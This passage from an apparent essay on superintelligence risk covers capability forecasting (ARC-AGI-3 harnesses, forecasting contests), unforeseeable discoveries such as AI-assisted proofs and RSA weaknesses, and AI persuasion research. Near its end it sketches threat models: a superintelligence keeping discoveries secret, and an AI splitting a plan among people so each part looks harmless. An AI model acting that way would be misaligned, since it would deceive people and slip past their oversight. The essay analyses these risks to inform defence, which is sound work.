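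An alarm for abilities nobody has named would have to work without advance knowledge of the task. In separate experiments, Howe tried a detector that looked for general changes inside a network without using labelled answers to the task. At first it seemed to give 34,200 training steps of warning. On fresh runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to respond mainly to changes Howe had made to the training rather than to the coming ability.

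### Abilities that change after training

Even a perfect forecast of a newly trained model's abilities would soon be out of date. PaLM, for example, correctly answered 8.8% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils. Google researchers then trained it further on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics, and the new version, Minerva, scored 33.6%. The score rose to 50.3% when they had Minerva answer each question many times and took its most common answer, which required more computation but no further training.

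Tools can have a similar effect. A model that has a 0.80 probability of getting each step right finishes 11% of ten-step tasks. If a program catches every mistake and lets the model retry each failed step once, the probability per step rises to 0.96 and the model finishes 66% of tasks, without any change to the model itself. Real tools miss some mistakes, and a model that fails a step once is more likely than usual to fail it again, so the real gain would be smaller.

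The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Its short puzzle games come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get only 48%. In the spring, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reported that no model from the biggest AI companies had reached 1%.

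OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 that summer, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of a game grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

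The employees changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's customers already used these settings, so the standard score had understated what the model could do for them, though OpenAI would prefer settings that suit its own products.

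ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, a provider adapter lets the model use the memory features its developer built for it.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Best from the largest companies | under 1% | not given | Push to Talk |
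| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November) | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (released in November) | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |

The ranking of models depends on the test setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard setup, while GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with an adapter. Someone who looked at the scores in March and expected several years of slow progress would have been wrong on either setup.

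The amount of computation GPT-6 Astra used during testing greatly affected its score on the standard setup but barely affected it with the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, although turning reasoning off gave 35.2%. With the adapter, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A test at low effort on the standard setup would have put the model more than 80 points below its best score with the adapter.

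A weaker model can also perform well with good software around it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses a freely available model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and scripts it may need again, and consults them as it plays. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, with no training on the test games. The games and conditions differed from those behind the scores in the table, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, to forecast what a published model will do, a developer also has to forecast what other people will build around it.

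ARC Prize, which designed the test, also made a wrong prediction. It expected that an AI system might learn to finish the games but would need many more actions than a person. With the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### The record of human forecasts

The best-documented test of AI forecasters began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, ran a contest with professional forecasters who earn money for accurate predictions. They gave probabilities for the best AI score on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3%, a result Google published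 for its Minerva model on June 30.

The forecasters came closer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from high school to professional level. They predicted a top score of 57.1%, and the best model got about 68%. This result and the previous one both fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasters had been overconfident as well as wrong.

The contest website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions, which explains part of the overconfidence but not all of it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which faced no such limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH predicted too much progress, and he believes most machine learning researchers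 would have been even less accurate. At least one person had called the test pointless because models were so far from being able to do it.

Forecasters could reasonably have been less sure. One reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that researchers had tried only a few models and methods on MATH by the time of the contest, so there was little basis for a narrow range. Forecasters needed to allow for ways of using a model that nobody had yet applied to the test, such as Minerva's voting method.

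Forecasters can improve with practice. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) describes registering his own forecasts for the following year. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the actual scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. Both were close to the middle of his range, though he was slightly too optimistic about MATH. Other forecasters underestimated progress again. This is one person's record on two tests, but it suggests that forecasters can predict progress on a test for a while once they know how fast scores are rising.

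Researchers who build AI have not reliably made better forecasts. In mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked hundreds of them when AI would reach various milestones. According to Grey and Segerie, the researchers expected it to take years for AI to write a high school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. ChatGPT, released that November, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, together did both.

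The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But when the question was about machines fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, so at least one of these forecasts can't have been carefully considered.

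More recent forecasts show the same difficulty over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, participants predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

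The same panel gave much later dates for AGI. To count as AGI, an AI system had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

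The often-quoted expert forecast of AGI by 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance would move the date by which AGI is as likely as not to the later 2050s. The definition is also demanding, because a single occupation that AI could not yet do would delay the date. Some of the abilities involved could therefore arrive long before 2050 in a system that still fails to qualify as AGI, and the panel's answer does not mean that most of them are decades away.

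### Predictions that were too early

People have also expected abilities far too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world champion 29 years after that deadline. The theorem took about as long if we generously count a 60-year-old algebra question that a program settled in 1996, and longer on a stricter reading. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026.

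In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and Hinton later said he had been thinking only of reading images and had got the timing wrong. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, so even an accurate forecast of AI's ability to read images would have been a poor guide to the future of the profession.

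Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest also overestimated progress on one of its four tests, which used pictures subtly altered to fool the model. They expected the best system to classify 70.4% of the pictures correctly by mid-2022, but progress was somewhat slower. Underestimating progress in mathematics while overestimating progress in resisting deliberate tricks is an uncomfortable combination for safety, although the evidence on resistance comes from only one test.

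Forecasters who expect very fast progress have had mixed results. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* covers a survey in which they predicted that AI would close most of the gap with the best humans on a set of AI research tasks during 2025. Partway through the year, a model given 32 hours in total had already passed the median human expert, though not the best. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that three researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

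AI models can also lose abilities. One of the small public models that Howe examined learned induction but partly lost it later in training. Something similar may have happened at a much larger scale in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to work out what its user wanted, a weakness he thought developers had overcome. A forecast that assumes abilities are permanent would miss such changes.

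### Abilities that nobody named

The forecasters in 2021 were wrong about MATH by almost 38 percentage points, but they had a test for the ability, so researchers saw the jump on the day Google announced it and could revise their expectations for the next year. Similarly, a safety team that expects a dangerous ability in 2030 loses three years of preparation if the ability arrives in 2027. If the team tests every new model for that ability, it can still find out in time to delay a release.

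If the team has not thought of an ability, it has no forecast date to revise. Forecasting surveys do not help much, because someone has to think of the ability before writing a question about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that was broader than most. About half of its questions concerned tests related to AI research, and the rest covered topics such as cyberattacks, loss of human control, company revenue and public opinion. Even perfect answers to all of them would not have revealed an ability that the questions left out.

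This has already happened with a harmless ability. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers published results on more than two dozen sets of language tasks, none of which involved writing a computer program. People who tried the model soon found that it could write simple programs from a description in English, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. The ability was easy to recognise once someone had asked for a program. The people who discovered it had good reason to tell others, but someone who discovers that a model is unusually good at fraud has a reason to keep quiet.

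## Dangers that could come from original research

People recognised GPT-3's programming ability as soon as they saw it because they already knew what a program was. Original research is harder to test for. A tester may be sure that a system will make discoveries without knowing what they will be or which of them could hurt anyone. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was unavoidable, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it.

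### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its future course. In short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

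Popper's reason for step 2 was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", which McDonough (2021) quotes in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*. The discovery of Neptune fits this claim, although it looks like a counterexample. The astronomers Adams and Le Verrier calculated from the odd movements of Uranus where an unseen planet had to be, and an observatory in Berlin then found it there. Their calculation was most of the discovery, so anyone who had predicted the calculation in full a few years earlier would have found the planet first.

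Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, then saying that nobody knows them now does not show that any exist. Similarly, a professor could tell a class that they will not know the answers to the questions they cannot answer, even if the exam contains no such questions. The objection is logically right but makes little practical difference, because the article accepts that past discoveries were often unexpected and that future ones probably will be too. Popper admitted that his reason for step 2 was not a logical proof and referred readers to a more formal one.

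He also allowed for some prediction. Economists can say what will probably happen under stated conditions. People can often foresee a kind of discovery, too. Some predicted television at the start of the 20th century without knowing how to build a set, and H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in 1914, although the bombs he imagined burned for days instead of exploding once.

Experts sometimes confuse what physics forbids, such as an engine that produces more energy than it takes in, with what they cannot see how to do. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, another physicist, Leo Szilard, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. During the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy predicted as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic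 bomb would never go off. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and did not lack imagination. Someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it impossible to destroy a city by bringing together two pieces of metal, each small enough to carry.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future discoveries. If that is right, a superintelligence could not say in advance what it was going to discover. Its developers could ask it to report each discovery before using it, but they could not approve a complete list at the start.

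### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn without looking. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are inventions that do some harm or are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

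Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that Szilard had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but researchers abroad would eventually have found the same trick, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

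Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

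Suppose each major invention has a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball. The chance of at least one black ball is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, after 100 inventions, and 63% after 1,000. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may be zero, but the example shows that a good record so far is weak evidence of safety if research is about to speed up.

The urn analogy is misleading in one way, because how dangerous a discovery is can depend on when it is made. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He notes that whether something is such a recipe depends on what else exists at the time. A disease that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield comes first. Researchers therefore have some influence over the risk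 through the order in which they work, but only for dangers they have thought of.

Bostrom also mentions civilisations destroyed by other people's inventions. European ships and weapons had that effect on many indigenous peoples in the Americas and Australia. This may be a closer comparison for superintelligence than the urn, since humans would not be the ones inventing the technology.

### What AI research had achieved by December 2026

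AI has already made discoveries. The best known is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the answer surprised nobody because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

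The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced earlier than almost everyone had expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis was one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and superforecasters had put the chance of anyone, including an AI, solving another of them by the end of the year at 10%. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the forecasting site Metaculus still gave a date in the 2040s in July, and 2035 just before the announcement.

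Anthropic did not foresee a mathematical result produced by its own model, Claude. Employees had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, after a first attempt failed, told it to "believe in yourself". According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Claude then worked for a day and a half, coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It did not find a proof, but it raised a known lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it does not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* called the problem "no closer to being solved".

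Both may have been right about the techniques. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. A forecaster trying in the summer to predict the proof would also have had to foresee the October result, which is a small example of Popper's point.

Alpöge took a large part in the work. He was combining two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Humans may also have been close to solving the problem themselves. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he said it still had many problems.

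Humans did less on the invariant subspace problem, which Kowal (2026), in *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce*, ranks among the hardest open questions in its field. If you spin a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every well-behaved rule for moving points in a certain infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, keeps the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. Experts had no settled view. They knew of rules in less regular spaces that kept no such part, but Per Enflo, who had found the first of them, argued in a 2023 preprint that Hilbert spaces had no such rules.

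Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December 2026. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the paper credits an internal Claude model, and that Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Mathematicians had been more clearly wrong about the Jacobian conjecture, which they believed to be true. Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

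In October, OpenAI overturned another belief, this time about arithmetic. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so a pair of 1,000-digit numbers needs about a million. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about n log n steps, or roughly 10,000 for the same pair if we ignore constant factors. Mathematicians widely believed nobody could do better, as Harvey mentions in a note on the new algorithm. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes algorithms from OpenAI that need very slightly fewer steps than n log n. AI came up with these algorithms, and people chose to publish them and examined them afterwards.

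### Protections that rest on difficulty

The new multiplication method is no threat to anyone, because the saving is tiny and nobody's safety depended on multiplication being slow. But people do rely on the belief that some other tasks are slow.

RSA, a widely used system for encrypting messages and signing documents, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly. Anyone may know the product, but only someone who knows the two primes can read the messages. Small numbers offer no protection, since a person can work out by hand that 3,233 is 53 × 61. A 1024-bit RSA key is about 309 digits long, and trying possible factors one by one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Better methods are known, and nobody has proved that a fast one is impossible. If an attacker found one, RSA would no longer be safe. Mathematicians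 once believed, also without proof, that multiplication could not be done much faster than by the method taught in school, and a faster method was found in 1960.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes one that gets past older protections on digital signatures and another that concerns factoring such keys in bulk. AI agents guided by human experts found both within weeks. For over a decade, experts had considered such keys too weak for new systems, so the results confirmed a known worry and did not break modern encryption.

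Old keys survive in old equipment, however, and their owners may have assumed the keys were not worth attacking. If factoring one key costs $10 million, a bank might have to worry, but a small clinic would not. If an attacker could spread most of that cost across 10,000 keys, each would cost about $1,000, and the clinic would become a target too, even though it had changed nothing.

The clinic might also never find out, because someone who factors a key can read copied messages without leaving a trace on the clinic's computers. Google DeepMind announced what it had found, but a criminal, a spy agency or a superintelligence with its own aims would have good reason to keep a discovery secret.

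People also rely on problems being hard to solve in fields other than cryptography. Most of the world is safe from home-made nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to produce, and many hospitals share patient records with the names removed, on the assumption that nobody will work out whose they are. Safety teams can list some of these assumptions and ask how long each would hold if a more capable researcher tested it, but they will find it harder to list the assumptions they don't know they are making.

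### What a computer-checked proof certifies

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. In ordinary mathematics, experts may need months or years to be confident in a difficult proof, because one bad step can ruin everything after it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* compares computer checking to using a calculator to check a sum. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced full confidence in the proof one day after its release, on four grounds:

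1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the steps.

The first and third are included because a computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. In the audit of the invariant subspace result, Go Check Yourself checked that the code referred to Hilbert spaces and not to the less regular spaces where counterexamples were already known. People have to do this part of the work because only they know what they meant to ask.

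A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. The check does not cover what people could do with the published theorem, so a proof checker would accept a valid proof that a method breaks a code as readily as a valid proof that nobody can break it.

Mathematicians had already explored the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis in hundreds of papers and books, but Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Any surprising uses are therefore more likely to come from the method than from the theorem. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the proof unreadable to humans, and Williams writes that it is too long and rough to tell yet whether its ideas will help elsewhere. One of the checkers that Sutherland (2026) lists in *Verification files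 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* got through the whole proof in about 28 minutes, while mathematicians expect to spend months on it.

People can therefore be certain that a discovery is correct long before they understand what it makes possible. This would be more worrying in machine design than it is in pure mathematics, because a strongly uncontainable system could produce a design that passes every check but also does something nobody thought to check for.

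### Can AI forecast discoveries?

Safety teams might hope to use one AI system to warn them about what others will discover. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this kind of forecasting in May with a set of questions called CUSP. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines, and asked six models up to four questions about each: whether it would happen by a certain date, which of four approaches would make it possible, how the model would go about it, and when it would become public.

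The models were good at choosing the right approach. For advances that came after its training data ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time and the weakest model 43.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. When predicting whether an advance would happen at all, no model was right more than 52.6% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

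Every model also predicted advances too late, by 5 to 36 months on average. In December 2025, for example, researchers published a way to make strong painkillers work better in mice without worsening their dangerous side effects. GPT-5.4 rated this advance unlikely by that month and gave November 2029 as its best estimate.

GPT-5.4 answered no on the grounds that the finding was very specific, and most very specific findings do not appear by any given date. This reasoning is fair, but it also applies to real discoveries, which are all specific. When Wu and colleagues gave models extra information from before the cut-off date, their forecasts improved but remained poor, so a lack of background knowledge was only part of the problem.

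The high score for choosing an approach is also less helpful than it looks, because the researchers had put the right answer on the list. When models had to propose their own approach, GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 out of 10 for matching what scientists later did, although its proposals were often feasible. A safety team may therefore get a good answer when it asks a model which of four dangerous discoveries is most likely, but if it asks what else could go wrong, the model will probably suggest a plausible danger other than the one that occurs.

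These models are older than the ones that produced the autumn's proofs, and newer ones may forecast better. But so far, models that are good at research have not been good at forecasting it. When someone asked Claude how likely it was that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". According to Mowshowitz, Claude's biggest mistake was failing to see the question as a sign that a proof might already exist.

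### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI could soon produce discoveries much faster than people are used to. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They expect AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a given model falls about tenfold each year and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold.

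If human and AI effort were equal at one unit each, then a year later humans would contribute 1.04 units and AI 25, raising the total from 2 to about 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if growth at these rates continued for even a few years, the world would probably get a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

One thought experiment about faster scientific progress compresses the century after 1925 into a decade. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who helped with the negotiations, wrote after the real crisis that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

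MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new weapons such as drone swarms and engineered diseases, but also "technologies we haven’t yet concretely anticipated". History supports this. In 1925, a careful person listing the dangerous technologies of the next hundred years might have included larger bombers and worse poison gas, but hardly computer viruses, since nobody had built an electronic computer. People had decades between the first computers and the first serious viruses to notice the problem. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, they would have had only a few years, while also dealing with everything else developed in that period.

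The calculation measures effort, though, and discoveries do not increase in proportion to effort. Researchers solve the easy problems first, and thousands of them working on one question will often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect uneven progress, with the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

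### Experiments, materials and time

Nielsen points out that nobody can deduce most of science from first principles. It depends on facts that someone has to observe, sometimes over many years. A superintelligence testing whether a medicine causes heart disease after five years might have to wait five years, unless it could learn the answer from existing data.

If a project takes four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments, thinking 100 times faster cuts the total from ten years to just over six, and even infinitely fast thinking could not bring it below six. A proof in pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, so the same speedup could cut ten years to about five weeks.

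Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the proofs of 2026 should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Williams thinks that may be wrong, and that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. The Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown expects models to become once-in-a-generation scientists in some key fields within a year. The 2026 results support Yudkowsky where a computer can check the answer in minutes, but they are much weaker evidence about laboratory science, where each check may take months and cost a great deal.

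Putting materials in place also takes time. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos imagines a superintelligence whose plan requires radio transmitters every 1,000 feet across the world. Even a superintelligence could not install them overnight, so people would have a chance to notice and intervene. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to remove many of today's obstacles, for example by using robots to gather data faster, but thinks new ones would then appear. Other researchers expect institutions to slow progress further.

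These limits offer little protection against the most dangerous inventions. Bostrom's imaginary bomb is catastrophic because it needs only glass, metal and a battery, so a shortage of materials would not delay anyone. Attacks on software and encryption need no unusual materials either. The same delays also slow the defence. A team of AI agents may find a flaw in an old encryption system in a few weeks, while the owners of the affected equipment need years to replace it.

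### The same dangers without superintelligence

Sotos concludes more broadly that superintelligence hardly matters. An intelligence can do harm only through things it controls or influences, such as weapons, laboratories, computer networks or people who listen to it. Humans already control all of these. They also have what Sotos calls savant software, which far exceeds people in one or two fields, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A malicious person with such software could do most of what people fear from a superintelligence, and sooner. Sotos considers biotechnology the most urgent case.

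He backs this with a calculation. Suppose N people could each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives t years is (1 − P)^(N × t). It falls to one half when:

t = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

If there are 3,000 such people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it, t is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more likely to do it than they are would shorten t by 28 days. With 30,000 people, t is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

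The result depends heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence is about as dangerous as one person. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. Adding it to the 3,000 people would cut the halfway point from 231 years to about 13. He answers that this is no worse than giving the same power to 50,000 more people, and that having that many capable people is both more likely and nearer than a murderous superintelligence. That claim was easier to defend in 2021, when superintelligence seemed further off.

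The events of 2026 lend Sotos some support, because none of the systems behind that year's results was a superintelligence, and human experts guided the agents in the RSA work. Nielsen makes a related point that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. Governments that guard laboratories and update encryption will be safer whether the attacker is a person, a person with narrow software or a much more intelligent system.

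Sotos charts which kinds of intelligence could cause each of a range of dangers. Nearly all of them, including nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and killer robots, do not require superintelligence. The exception is "new inventions", which he lists only under superintelligence. He thinks an attacker would not need to invent a weapon while existing ones were unguarded. But if governments follow his advice and secure the existing ones, a superintelligence would have more reason to invent something else, and governments would not know what to guard.

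## Social skill, persuasion and manipulation

A superintelligence that could get people to act for it might cause harm without inventing anything. Sotos includes the people who listen to an intelligence among the means by which it can do harm, and Bostrom's first definition of superintelligence included social skill. In short written conversations, AI systems already change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. It is much less clear how far that advantage could grow.

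### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion removes options by force, and nudging changes how options are presented.

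Suppose a doctor wants a patient to take a blood pressure drug. The doctor could show the patient the trial results, which is rational persuasion, or falsely say that the pharmacy is about to run out, which is manipulation. Refusing all other treatment until the patient agrees would be coercion. Sending the prescription automatically unless the patient objects would be a nudge.

The patient might end up healthier in every case. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to decide, and it may also breach the right to freedom of thought. It causes outcome harm only if it works and leaves the person worse off.

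Persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation when every statement is true. A financial adviser can mislead a client by mentioning only the advantages of an investment, and the client can't object without knowing what the adviser left out. If a superintelligence misled people this way, there might be nobody who knew enough to notice.

### What social skill adds

Social skill includes working out what others want and fear, as well as winning arguments. Suppose a seller would accept as little as £200,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to £250,000. If the buyer can infer the seller's limit, they may get the house for little more than £200,000 without lying.

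Trust builds up over many dealings. An adviser who has been right for ten years can probably get one bad recommendation accepted without much checking.

Someone who is good at organising people can divide a plan so that each part looks harmless. One person rents a warehouse, another orders equipment and a third writes software, and none of them knows enough to be alarmed. Humans already do this, but a superintelligence could do it better and with many more people at once. Researchers have mostly tested persuasion in single conversations, so they know much less about AI's ability to bargain, earn trust over years or organise groups.

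### Influence that nobody has catalogued

Human psychology is probably a rich domain, in which better strategies keep turning up. The strategies psychologists have described are also an unreliable guide to what works. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight approaches. Two that psychological research supports are moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

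The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models, but it made little difference to how persuasive Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 were in the first experiment. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 percentage points to 13.

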